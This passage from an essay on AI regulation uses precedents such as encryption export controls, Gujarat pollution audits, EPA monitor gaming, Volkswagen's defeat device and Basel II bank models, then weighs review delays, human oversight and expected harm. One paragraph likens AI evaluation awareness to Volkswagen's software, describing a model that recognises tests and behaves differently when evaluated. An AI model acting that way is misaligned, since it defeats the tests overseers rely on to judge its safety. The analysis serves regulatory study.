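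Opponents of AI controls often cite this as a case of futility, and there is good evidence for that. Comparable products were readily available from foreign producers, as WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* points out, so the controls could not keep strong encryption from a determined buyer. But the cost to American companies seems to have mattered at least as much. President Clinton loosened the controls in 1996 after technology companies complained of lost sales. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* concludes that when the government gave up its plan to keep a way of decrypting everyone's data, the decisive argument was the damage to the American technology industry's growth abroad. Both problems came from foreign competition, since a customer who bought a foreign product got the encryption anyway and an American company lost the sale.

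The decision has lasted. Diffie and Landau record in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that it survived the attacks of 2001. New America's *With Encryption Once Again Under Threat* credits it with helping the internet economy grow, but New America campaigns for strong encryption, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The controls also did some damage after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that attackers could force a connection to use them. A rule meant to protect American security had weakened American websites, which is an example of what Hirschman called perversity.

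In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use the episode as a warning against restricting AI. The comparison fits open-weight models best, because people can copy them as easily as encryption software. It fits the training of frontier models much less well, because a programmer could write strong encryption on an ordinary computer, but training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which governments can at least partly track. Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker as much as a defender. The availability of foreign products is no reason to reject a rule that makes domestic developers report their accidents.

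### Factory inspections in Gujarat

An outmatched regulator usually asks for more inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of more inspections with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, and the researchers required it to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants complied only slightly more.

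This is because the regulator already had some idea of where to look. When its staff chose which plants to inspect, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those cases, so ordinary violators had little to fear from an extra visit. Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a model of enforcement, in which inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. A legislature that took away the inspectors' discretion, perhaps because it feared favouritism, would lose two-thirds of each inspection's benefit.

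Even so, the regulator's information was poor, and an earlier trial had shown how much could be achieved with better information. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had needed a yearly report from a private auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites claims that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200–300, less than the cost of taking the measurements. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that later checks found 59% of plants over the limit for particles in their smoke, but ordinary audits cited only 7% of plants for it. If all of those citations were correct, p was about 12%.

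Almost everyone involved thought the audits were useless. The regulator hardly looked at the reports because it didn't trust them. The industry then made the futility argument to the state's High Court, asking it to abolish the audits because the regulator didn't act on them, but the court refused.

The trial covered 473 plants. For half of them, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

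- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they linked the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share by 80%, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the plants responded by cutting pollution by 28%, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most.

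Gujarat's regulator approved the new system in 2012 but did not put it into effect until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development policy. Since then, software has assigned the auditors, so neither the plants nor the officials can choose them.

The state later required 318 coal-burning plants in and around the city of Surat to install devices that measure their emissions continuously. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the regulator moved 162 of these plants, chosen at random, into a market for pollution permits. The regulator capped the plants' total emissions, let them trade permits, and fined any plant that ended a period with too few. Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas under the old rules plants had met the standard only 66% of the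 time. They emitted 20–30% less than the plants outside the market, and reducing pollution cost about 11% less.

Both groups had the monitoring devices, so better measurement alone does not explain the difference. The regulator could not use the readings as legal grounds for a penalty under the old rules, but it could in the market, where it fined a couple of plants in the first period. The state has since brought all the original plants into the market and opened another market in Ahmedabad, according to The Week's *India's first pollution market cuts emissions* (2025).

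Gujarat is an encouraging precedent for AI auditing, but it differs from AI in several ways. Inspectors can measure smoke in milligrams and compare it with a fixed limit, whereas there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. Gujarat also had many plants and enough audit firms to assign at random, while AI has a handful of frontier developers and few organisations able to examine their models. Random assignment achieves much less if only three auditors are competent and all of them hope for work from the same developers. (The seventh step considers independent AI audits.) The reforms were also slow, with the market proposed in 2010 and opened in 2019. Factory chimneys changed very little in those nine years, but AI would change too much for a regulator to take that long.

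### Tests that the regulated could see coming

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the level of fine particles in outdoor air and checks it at more than 1,200 monitoring sites. Many sites use filters that staff have to collect and analyse in a laboratory. The EPA estimates that this costs about $41,000 a year per site for daily readings and $21,000 for one reading every six days. About 600 sites followed the six-day schedule, which saved about $12 million a year. The EPA publishes the sampling dates in advance.

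Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Around sites monitored every sixth day, the air contained 1.6% fewer particles on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit, and almost vanished after a period of clean air. There was no gap around sites monitored daily, and the gap around a six-day site disappeared when its monitor closed.

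Those percentages are largest in counties near the limit, where even a small difference can decide whether a county passes. Suppose the limit is 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and a county has 16 on unmonitored days and 7% less on monitored ones. The monitor records 14.9 and the county passes, although its true average is 15.8.

Local governments may have contributed to the gaming. A county that fails faces stricter permits for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Cities can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to do so on monitored days. Counties with many makers of wood products, which often run well below full capacity, were also more likely to have large gaps. Coal power plants, by contrast, often run around the clock, and slowing down for a day would be expensive. The amount of gaming therefore depended partly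 on how much it cost polluters to change their behaviour on monitored days.

Zou considered several remedies. Random monitoring dates would help in principle, but staff have to plan their visits, and local officials who know the dates could warn the factories. Reading the monitors every third day made the gap much smaller. Continuous monitors would be better still. The EPA has approved more of them since 2009, but at the pace Zou observed, they would not replace the whole fine-particle network until 2035. They can also be switched off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of shutdowns that looked strategic.

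Volkswagen automated this kind of evasion. Before approving a new car, regulators ran it on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. The software in Volkswagen's diesel engines checked for signs of the test, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car's wheels were spinning, and turned the emission controls fully on only when it found them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

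A small outside group found the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments into three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on ordinary roads. The Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled its cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator tested the updated cars, found that they still exceeded the limit, and joined the EPA in withholding approval of the next year's models. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

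The EPA responded with tests that manufacturers could not predict. The European Union, which had already been preparing on-road tests, required them for new types of car from September 2017 and for all new cars from September 2019. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because portable instruments are less precise. Roadside measurements have since found much lower emissions from diesel cars approved under the new test. The EU could have acted sooner. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that the authorities had known for over a decade that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. As in the Hugging Face case, the problem remained uncorrected long after someone had noticed it.

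Evaluation awareness in AI models resembles Volkswagen's software, and the equivalent of an on-road test would be checking how a model behaves in real use. But the two cases differ in three ways. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, so a regulator could hope to deter them, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Surprise visits help when a factory's managers would otherwise prepare for a known date, but not when a model can recognise a test from its content. And a car on the road shows its emissions within minutes, while a model may not show a dangerous capability in real use until somebody misuses it.

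Zou's method also needed a second measurement that the polluters couldn't influence, which came from satellites. AI regulators have no equivalent, and the closest thing is the developer's own records of ordinary use, which a regulator could compare with test results if it had the right to see them.

### Banks that calculated their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors do. Until 2007, the international Basel standards put loans into a few broad categories and required a fixed amount of capital for each. The next version, Basel II, let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate risk, with a supervisor's approval. A bank needed more capital for loans that its model rated as riskier. This was meant to avoid requiring too much capital for safe loans, but it also gave each bank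 a reason to report low risk.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German loan records to see whether banks did so. German banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time. A company might therefore have loans from two banks that both had to estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, when only one bank's estimate yet affected how much capital that bank needed. For the same company in the same year, the estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected capital.

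Banks underreported risk most on the loans they rated safest, where doing so reduced their capital requirements most. They reported an average default risk of 0.06% for this group, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. As a result, they needed only €1.90 of capital for each €100 of unsecured lending in the group, when the actual default rate would have required €6.10. With accurate figures for all loans under the new system, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. They also charged higher interest on loans under the new system than on loans under the old rules, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than their models implied.

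The supervisors had approved every model and still missed this. They were checking hundreds of models one at a time, with too little data on each to prove a bias, and they could not see the interest rates. The largest effect was on new loans, which had no earlier estimates for comparison. Behn and colleagues don't claim that the banks committed fraud, and they leave open whether the reform was harmful overall, since it led the large banks to lend more. They also doubt that more supervisors or official models would have solved the problem. Once a number determines how much capital a bank needs, the bank has a reason to change its lending in ways that make the number less accurate.

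Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, had made a broader case for simple rules in a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, written with Vasileios Madouros. To calculate a frisbee's path, one needs to know its speed, its spin and the wind. A dog catches it by running so that the frisbee stays at a roughly constant angle in its view. Haldane argued that financial regulators should do something similar, for these reasons:

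1. In a complex system, nobody knows the true probabilities, and past data cover too few crises to reveal them.
2. A model with many parameters fits the accidents of past data, so it can predict the future worse than a rough rule does.
3. Complicated rules need more staff to enforce and give firms more places to hide risk.
4. Therefore, as a system becomes more complex, its rules should become simpler.

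The Basel standards had instead grown from 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600. Haldane's main evidence came from about 100 large banks just before the 2008 crisis. A bank's leverage ratio, its capital divided by its total assets, predicted failure better than the ratio that adjusted the assets for risk.

A leverage ratio is simple, but it requires as much capital for a safe government bond as for a speculative loan, so a bank that has to meet only that ratio will prefer the loan, which earns more. The authorities therefore combined the two approaches by adding a minimum leverage ratio to the risk-based rules. In 2017 they also agreed on floors for the models. One floor sets the lowest default risk that a bank may report, which is 0.05% for most loans to companies. German banks reported an average of 0.06% even for their safest loans, so this floor would have corrected little of the problem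 there. The more important floor prevents a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method requires €100 million of capital and the models imply €60 million, the bank needs €72.5 million. The EU began phasing in this floor in 2025, so its effects are not yet clear.

The authorities also inspected more. In 2017 the European Central Bank launched a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff, more than twice the staff of the European Commission's AI safety unit.

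AI developers resemble these banks when they judge how dangerous their own models are and write safety frameworks based on that judgement. Loans default often enough that anyone with the records can check a bank's predictions within a few years. But if an AI developer puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at one in 100,000 when it is really one in 1,000, nothing is likely to happen for decades to prove it wrong. AI also lacks an equivalent of the leverage ratio. Computing power and revenue are easy to measure, but there is no record of past disasters to show how well either predicts danger, and better algorithms make a computing threshold less accurate every year.

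The interest rates are a more useful parallel. The banks' commercial decisions revealed more than their reports did, so an AI regulator could ask how a developer treats its own models. If a company reports that a model is safe to run unsupervised but does not run it that way on its own servers, the regulator should ask why.

### What separates the cases

The table compares the five episodes on the points that matter most for an AI rule.

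| Episode | Could the regulator detect more? | Could anyone undo the harm? | Was a simpler rule available? | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Hardly, because foreign sellers were out of reach | No, nobody could recall copies | Yes, a technical review | Relaxed the controls |
| Gujarat | Yes, with independent auditors and continuous monitors | Partly, since emissions can fall but damaged health may not recover | Yes, a cap on total emissions | Reformed the audits, then created a market |
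| Air monitors | Yes, with more frequent readings | Partly, as in Gujarat | Not needed, because the limit was already simple | Slowly moved to continuous monitors |
| Volkswagen | Yes, with on-road tests | Partly, since it could repair or buy back cars | Not needed, for the same reason | Changed the tests |
| Banks | Only slowly, as loans defaulted | Partly, since banks can rebuild capital, but not the losses of a crisis | Yes, floors and a leverage ratio | Combined simple and complex rules |

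The encryption controls were the only case that ended in much less regulation, and the only one in which regulators could not get better detection. Where a better measurement existed, the authorities kept the limit and changed how they checked it. In banking, measurement stayed poor, so regulators added rules that depend less on what banks report. For an AI rule with a low p, this suggests looking first for better measurement and then for a cruder rule that requires less measurement. The futility argument becomes convincing only if neither can be found.

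A regulator has more time for that search when the harm is reversible. Gujarat could tolerate bad audits for years while it tested a reform, because each year's mistakes did limited damage and the next year's rule could be better. A regulator can't wait like this when a dangerous model's weights might be published, because publication can't be undone. But once copies are everywhere, that same fact is a reason to drop rules about who may have them, as it was for encryption by 2000.

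The record gives some support to Becker's doubts about relying on large fines. In the Gujarat audit trial, plants cut their pollution because the regulator was more likely to learn of it, even though fines didn't increase. American law already allowed a fine of up to $37,500 for each illegal Volkswagen, or about $18 billion for the roughly 480,000 such cars in the United States, and the company still cheated for years. One violator doesn't prove that large fines fail, since nobody counts the companies they deterred. The doubled inspections in Gujarat also show that a higher chance of inspection does little at a plant if the serious penalties apply only to other plants. That is another reason for an AI regulator to concentrate on the riskiest developers.

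### Choosing a precedent

People on either side of a debate about AI can support their view with one of these cases. An opponent of compulsory testing before release can cite Volkswagen to show that tests are easy to cheat, and a supporter can cite it to show that better tests work. Someone who wants lighter rules can point out that the internet flourished after the export controls ended in 2000. Someone who wants stricter rules can reply that in December 2000 Congress shielded most privately traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, from regulation, and that the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis later called this a key turning point on the way to the crisis.

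The record also omits companies whose cheating, unlike Volkswagen's software, was never found, so the known cases make detection look easier than it is. The Gujarat studies have a different bias, because the regulator there wanted to improve and invited researchers in. A regulator that resists reform would probably achieve less with the same tools.

A fairer method is to describe the AI rule before looking at how any of the precedents turned out. The description would cover what the regulator measures, whether the developer can tell when it is being measured, whether the developer can withdraw the product after release, and whether there is a cruder measure that the developer can't influence. The answers may point to different precedents for different parts of one law. For example, a law might require developers to estimate their own models' risks, test the models before release and keep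 dangerous weights private. The first duty resembles the case of the German banks, and the second resembles Volkswagen's. The third resembles encryption only after the weights have leaked or a foreign developer has published an equivalent model, because until then the developer holds the only copy.

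## Fifth step: work out what the rule costs as AI improves

The encryption controls ended largely because they cost American companies sales. Even a rule that prevents real harm can cost too much. The inefficiency argument is that a rule's yearly cost, K, grows as AI improves, which is true of only some costs. Keeping a useful system off the market costs more as the system gets better, and having a person check its decisions can too. Paperwork and testing should become cheaper, because AI can do more of the work.

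### What a month of delay costs

Suppose a medical AI system would save 1,200 lives a year, and a regulator delays it three months for a review. The delay leads to 300 deaths the system would have prevented, so the review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 300 deaths. If a better system would save 2,400 lives a year, the same review has to prevent more than 600.

The number of lives the review saves depends on the faults it might find. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the system has a hidden fault that would kill 20,000 patients before anyone noticed, and a 40% chance that the review would find and correct such a fault. On average the review saves 0.05 × 0.4 × 20,000 = 400 lives, which is enough to justify it in the first case but not in the second.

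It matters why the benefit doubled, though. If the system makes better decisions for the same patients, the delay leads to twice as many deaths, and the review saves no more lives than before. But if twice as many hospitals use the system, a hidden fault would also reach about twice as many patients. The review would then save 800 lives while the delay led to 600 deaths, so the review would still be worth having. Anyone who argues from AI's growing benefits should therefore say how much of the growth comes from better systems and how much from wider use.

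Many delays do less harm than this. If the old version stays in use while the regulator reviews its successor, patients lose only the improvement. If the new version would save 1,500 lives a year instead of 1,200, a three-month delay leads to 75 more deaths. If hospitals need those three months anyway to train their staff, and can do so during the review, the delay may do no harm.

Other delays are far more expensive than the paperwork behind them. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier cite official figures on the environmental assessments that American agencies must write before major projects. The average assessment cost between $250,000 and $2 million and took 1,675 days, more than four and a half years. Rules also keep some products off the market entirely. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the EU's data protection law led about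 a third of the apps in Google's store to leave.

Driverless taxis are one of the few AI products whose weekly benefit anyone has estimated. Waymo, the largest American operator, calculated in a safety update that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving just over 4 million miles a week. Suspending the service for three months at that scale would have led to about 11 more such crashes, and suspending a fleet twice the size would have led to about 23. Both figures assume that people would have made the same trips in cars with average human drivers.

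### How much safer Waymo's cars are

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that the cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

Waymo's researchers estimate how often human drivers would have crashed by using police reports from the counties where the cars operate, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where the cars drive most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because federal estimates suggest that about 32% of these are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues,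 2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison.

The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the cities in it get hardly any snow. The human drivers include people who were drunk or half asleep, so the figures don't show that the cars are safer than a sober and attentive driver. Waymo also lacked the public data to compare its cars with taxi drivers.

An outside study found a similar result for injuries. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, used crash reports that companies filed between 2021 and 2024. It counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the total. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall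 reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars crashed slightly more often than people. The whole comparison is based on 64 Waymo crashes.

The researchers could not do the same for any other company. Operators must report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, which only Waymo volunteers. So outsiders can't tell whether delaying one of its competitors would cause deaths or prevent them. A duty to report mileage would add very little to K, and it would help show what other rules cost.

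### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Many rules require a person to check an AI system's decisions, and the EU's AI Act relies heavily on such oversight for high-risk systems. Let a be the share of cases that the system gets right by itself, v the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and u the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review raises accuracy only if

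**(1 − a) × v > a × u**

Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of a system's errors and overturns 10% of its right answers. If the system is right 60% of the time, review raises accuracy to 66%. If the system improves to 83%, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to about 80%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. To improve accuracy at 83%, a reviewer must be about five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. At 99%, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely.

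Some systems are already well ahead of the people who might review them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announces a study, published in Science, of a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a leading medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that there were 304 of the hard cases and that doctors without reference materials solved 22% of them.

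Microsoft compared the system alone with doctors alone, so the study doesn't estimate u or v. Doctors who would solve only 36% of the cases alone might still recognise some of the system's mistakes, particularly if they tend to fail on different cases. The simulation also did not show what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Park mentions the news site TechCrunch, which objected that specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. We should learn more from a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

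The best-known evidence on people and AI working together is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than today's, so the size of the effect may have changed. But if the pattern still holds, human review will make results worse in more and more tasks as AI overtakes people.

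### Why reviewers lose skill

The formula treats v as fixed, but it probably falls as systems improve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. The argument runs as follows:

1. A more capable system needs a person to step in less often.
2. The person therefore gets less practice and knows less about what the system is doing at any moment.
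3. After approving many requests that turned out to be fine, the person stops reading them closely.
4. When the system finally fails, the person is badly prepared to take over.

AI agents make this worse because they produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. People are also more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and her co-authors describe experienced programmers who took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Some of their evidence comes from early studies and users' own accounts, so it doesn't show how fast v falls.

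The cost of catching an error can rise steeply as a system improves. Suppose each check takes a reviewer two minutes and costs $2. If the system makes one error in 100 decisions and reviewers catch half of them, each error caught costs $400. If the system improves to one error in 10,000 decisions and reviewers still catch half, each error caught costs $40,000. If they get bored and catch only a tenth, the cost rises to $200,000. That may be reasonable for an error that could kill someone, but it is hard to justify for a misfiled invoice.

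Mitchell and her co-authors would keep human review, but they want developers to build in pauses that make reviewers think, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills up. These measures all add to K. A law could at least have regulators plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them, to make sure the money isn't wasted. A rule that only requires a person to approve each decision can be expensive even when v is close to zero.

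Checking fewer decisions is another option. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied records of AI agents at work and found that an agent's recent errors helped them predict later ones. This suggests that reviewers should step in after a warning sign and leave the agent alone for longer when nothing has gone wrong. In the paper's simulations, switching control this way did better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout. But the model assumes that the human is reliable and sees errors as they happen, and Mitchell and her co-authors give reasons to doubt both.

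### Rare errors that an average hides

A system can make fewer errors than people and still do more harm. Suppose that over 10,000 cases, doctors make 500 errors that cost $10,000 each, or $5 million in total. An AI system makes only 100 errors, but two of them cost $3 million each. If the other 98 cost $10,000 each, the total is almost $7 million. If such serious errors can occur only in a recognisable 5% of cases, reviewing just those cases costs a twentieth as much as reviewing everything, and the system can decide the rest without review.

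Waymo's cars have had a problem of this kind with school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the cars could slow down or stop and then drive past the bus. Waymo recalled the cars and reported that it had finished updating their software in November 2025, but most of the incidents under investigation happened after that. In November 2026 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating whether the update had worked. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, and that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March.

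Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions in these cases, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so crash statistics would have missed the problem. Even a very good record doesn't rule out rare disasters. If a certain kind of crash has never happened in 271 million miles, its true rate could be as high as one in 90 million miles, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about two such crashes a year. Because all the cars run much the same software, a fault in one is probably present in thousands.

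Having a person involved did not always help. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped behind a school bus, got help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A rule requiring human assistance in difficult situations would have added to K without preventing this violation. Testing the car and its remote operator with a stopped school bus might have exposed the problem before the service opened.

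### How American rules for driverless cars have changed

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA is removing some requirements and preparing others. In June 2026 the agency proposed dropping the manual brake pedal requirement for vehicles designed never to have a human driver, though they would still have to meet the same performance requirements. It is also considering whether such vehicles need mirrors. Like the warning triangle rule for driverless trucks, these requirements now add expense while preventing almost no harm.

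The new requirements will cover how the cars behave. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule that would identify the skills an automated driving system needs and set objective, repeatable tests for them. NHTSA hopes to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends, so the old design rules may disappear well before the tests exist. Until then, the agency will depend mainly on investigations and recalls, and a recall doesn't always solve the problem, as the school-bus case shows.

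Regulators can also limit the number of vehicles. In July, NHTSA let Amazon's Zoox charge for rides in up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels over two years, once states and cities approve, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). A bill in Washington, D.C., would allow each operator only 200 vehicles, as Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*.

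A cap like this delays every vehicle above the limit. Suppose an operator would otherwise run 1,000 cars in the city, each driving 1,000 miles a week. If they were as much safer than human drivers as Waymo's cars are elsewhere, they would prevent about ten serious-injury crashes a year, while the 200 allowed under the cap would prevent about two. The cap would therefore result in about eight more of these crashes a year. The figure would be lower if people took robotaxis instead of the metro, and the bill has other aims, such as giving drivers the right to organise. A cap makes more sense for a new operator with no safety record, because it limits the damage while evidence is collected. It should rise as the record improves.

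### Rules that start when AI can do the compliance work

The costs described so far rise with capability, but the cost of proving compliance should fall. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that AI systems can already do some of the work that AI laws require, and will be able to do much more of it. They can test other models, search them for weaknesses, watch for incidents and draft reports to the regulator. O'Keefe and Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, but agree that estimates of K that ignore this are too high.

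Compliance costs are large. California estimated that companies would initially spend about $55 billion complying with its consumer privacy law. The average firm spends an estimated 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. There is also a precedent for costs falling faster than officials expected. Complying with President Obama's plan to cut power plant emissions turned out much cheaper than first estimated, mainly because renewable energy became cheaper.

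O'Keefe and Frazier propose using this to decide when a rule should begin. A legislature would pass the law now, but the law would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. They call this an automatability trigger. Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to create a pathogen. At present, finding out whether a model does so takes expensive work by human experts, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small one. Under the trigger, the law would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed which:

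- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- was available to every affected company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model;
- produced a summary that a person could check.

Unlike the usual thresholds, a trigger of this kind caps what each company pays for the test. A law that applies only to models trained with a certain amount of computing power spares small companies, but it doesn't limit the cost to the companies it covers. The trigger also gives software companies reason to expect a market for a good test.

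The trigger's main weakness, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that the danger may arrive before its condition is met. Suppose a rule would cost $50 million a year now and $10 million a year once AI can do the work, which takes two years. If the rule would prevent $30 million of harm in the first year, waiting that year saves $20 million. But if more capable models raise the preventable harm to $90 million in the second year, waiting another year loses $40 million. The trigger depends only on the cost of compliance, so it would not respond to the increase in harm. A legislature could set a date by which the law must take effect, or have it take effect earlier if models pass a certain level of danger.

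The conditions are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an official would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see it catch them all. Far fewer than that exist, and nobody should want to create more. Officials could use a looser standard, but the "1%" would then be mostly a guess. O'Keefe and Frazier note that it is hard to predict how much a tool will save real companies. Developers who dislike the law would also have a reason to keep a good test to themselves, since the law takes effect only when the test is available to everyone.

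Some costs would remain however capable AI tools became. AI agents cannot guard a data centre in person, and some tests need human participants. If a law makes a developer wait six months before publishing a model's weights, better tools cannot shorten the wait.

### When K outgrows the harm prevented

Whether a rule becomes more or less worthwhile therefore depends largely on how much of its cost comes from delay. The table compares two invented rules that each cost $40 million a year now. In this example, as AI improves, the benefit of the systems doubles and the cost of documents and tests falls by 80%.

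| Yearly cost | Three-month review before release | Testing and incident reports, with little delay |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and tests, now | $5 million | $38 million |
| Delay, now | $35 million | $2 million |
| **K now** | **$40 million** | **$40 million** |
| Documents and tests, later | $1 million | $7.6 million |
| Delay, later | $70 million | $4 million |
| **K later** | **$71 million** | **$11.6 million** |

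If each rule prevents $60 million of harm a year throughout, the review passes the test at first but later fails it, while the reporting rule becomes much better value. The review would still pass if the harm it prevented grew by about a fifth. Having people check every decision also costs more as AI improves if the system is already better than its reviewers, because they have more right answers to overturn.

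A legislature can sometimes stop the cost of delay from growing. If the review takes three months because the tests take that long, better AI might finish them in two weeks, and the later cost of delay would fall from $70 million to about $11 million. The law should then hold the system back until the tests are complete, instead of for a fixed three months. This won't work if the wait is meant to give hospitals time to repair their software before attackers get the same model, because faster tests wouldn't reduce the time hospitals need.

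## Sixth step: work out the harm the rule would prevent as AI improves

The last example assumed that each rule keeps preventing $60 million of harm a year. People who want tighter control expect that figure to rise. A rule prevents e × H of harm. If the regulator finds half as many faults, and e halves as a result, but expected harm H triples, the rule prevents 1.5 times as much harm as before. Anyone who argues that worsening enforcement makes a rule pointless therefore has to show that e is falling faster than H is rising.

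Suppose the harm without a rule (H) is $100 million a year, and the rule prevents 20% of it (e). Suppose also that e halves every two years, so it is 5% after four years. If H doubles every year, it reaches $1.6 billion by then, and the rule prevents $80 million a year, four times as much as at the start. If H grows by only 20% a year, it reaches about $207 million, and the rule prevents about $10 million a year, half as much as at the start.

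### How fast expected harm could grow

For deliberate misuse, a rough estimate of H is the number of people able to carry out an attack, times the share who try each year, times the damage each attack does. Suppose 1,000 people can carry out a certain attack, one in 10,000 of them tries each year, and each attack does $1 billion of damage. H is then $100 million. If an AI model gives 100,000 people the same ability, H rises to $10 billion, although each attack does no more damage than before. Even if a rule's e meanwhile fell from 20% to 1%, the rule would prevent five times as much harm as before.

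H can also fall. If defenders use the same model to repair their systems and this cuts the damage from each attack by 99%, H returns to $100 million.

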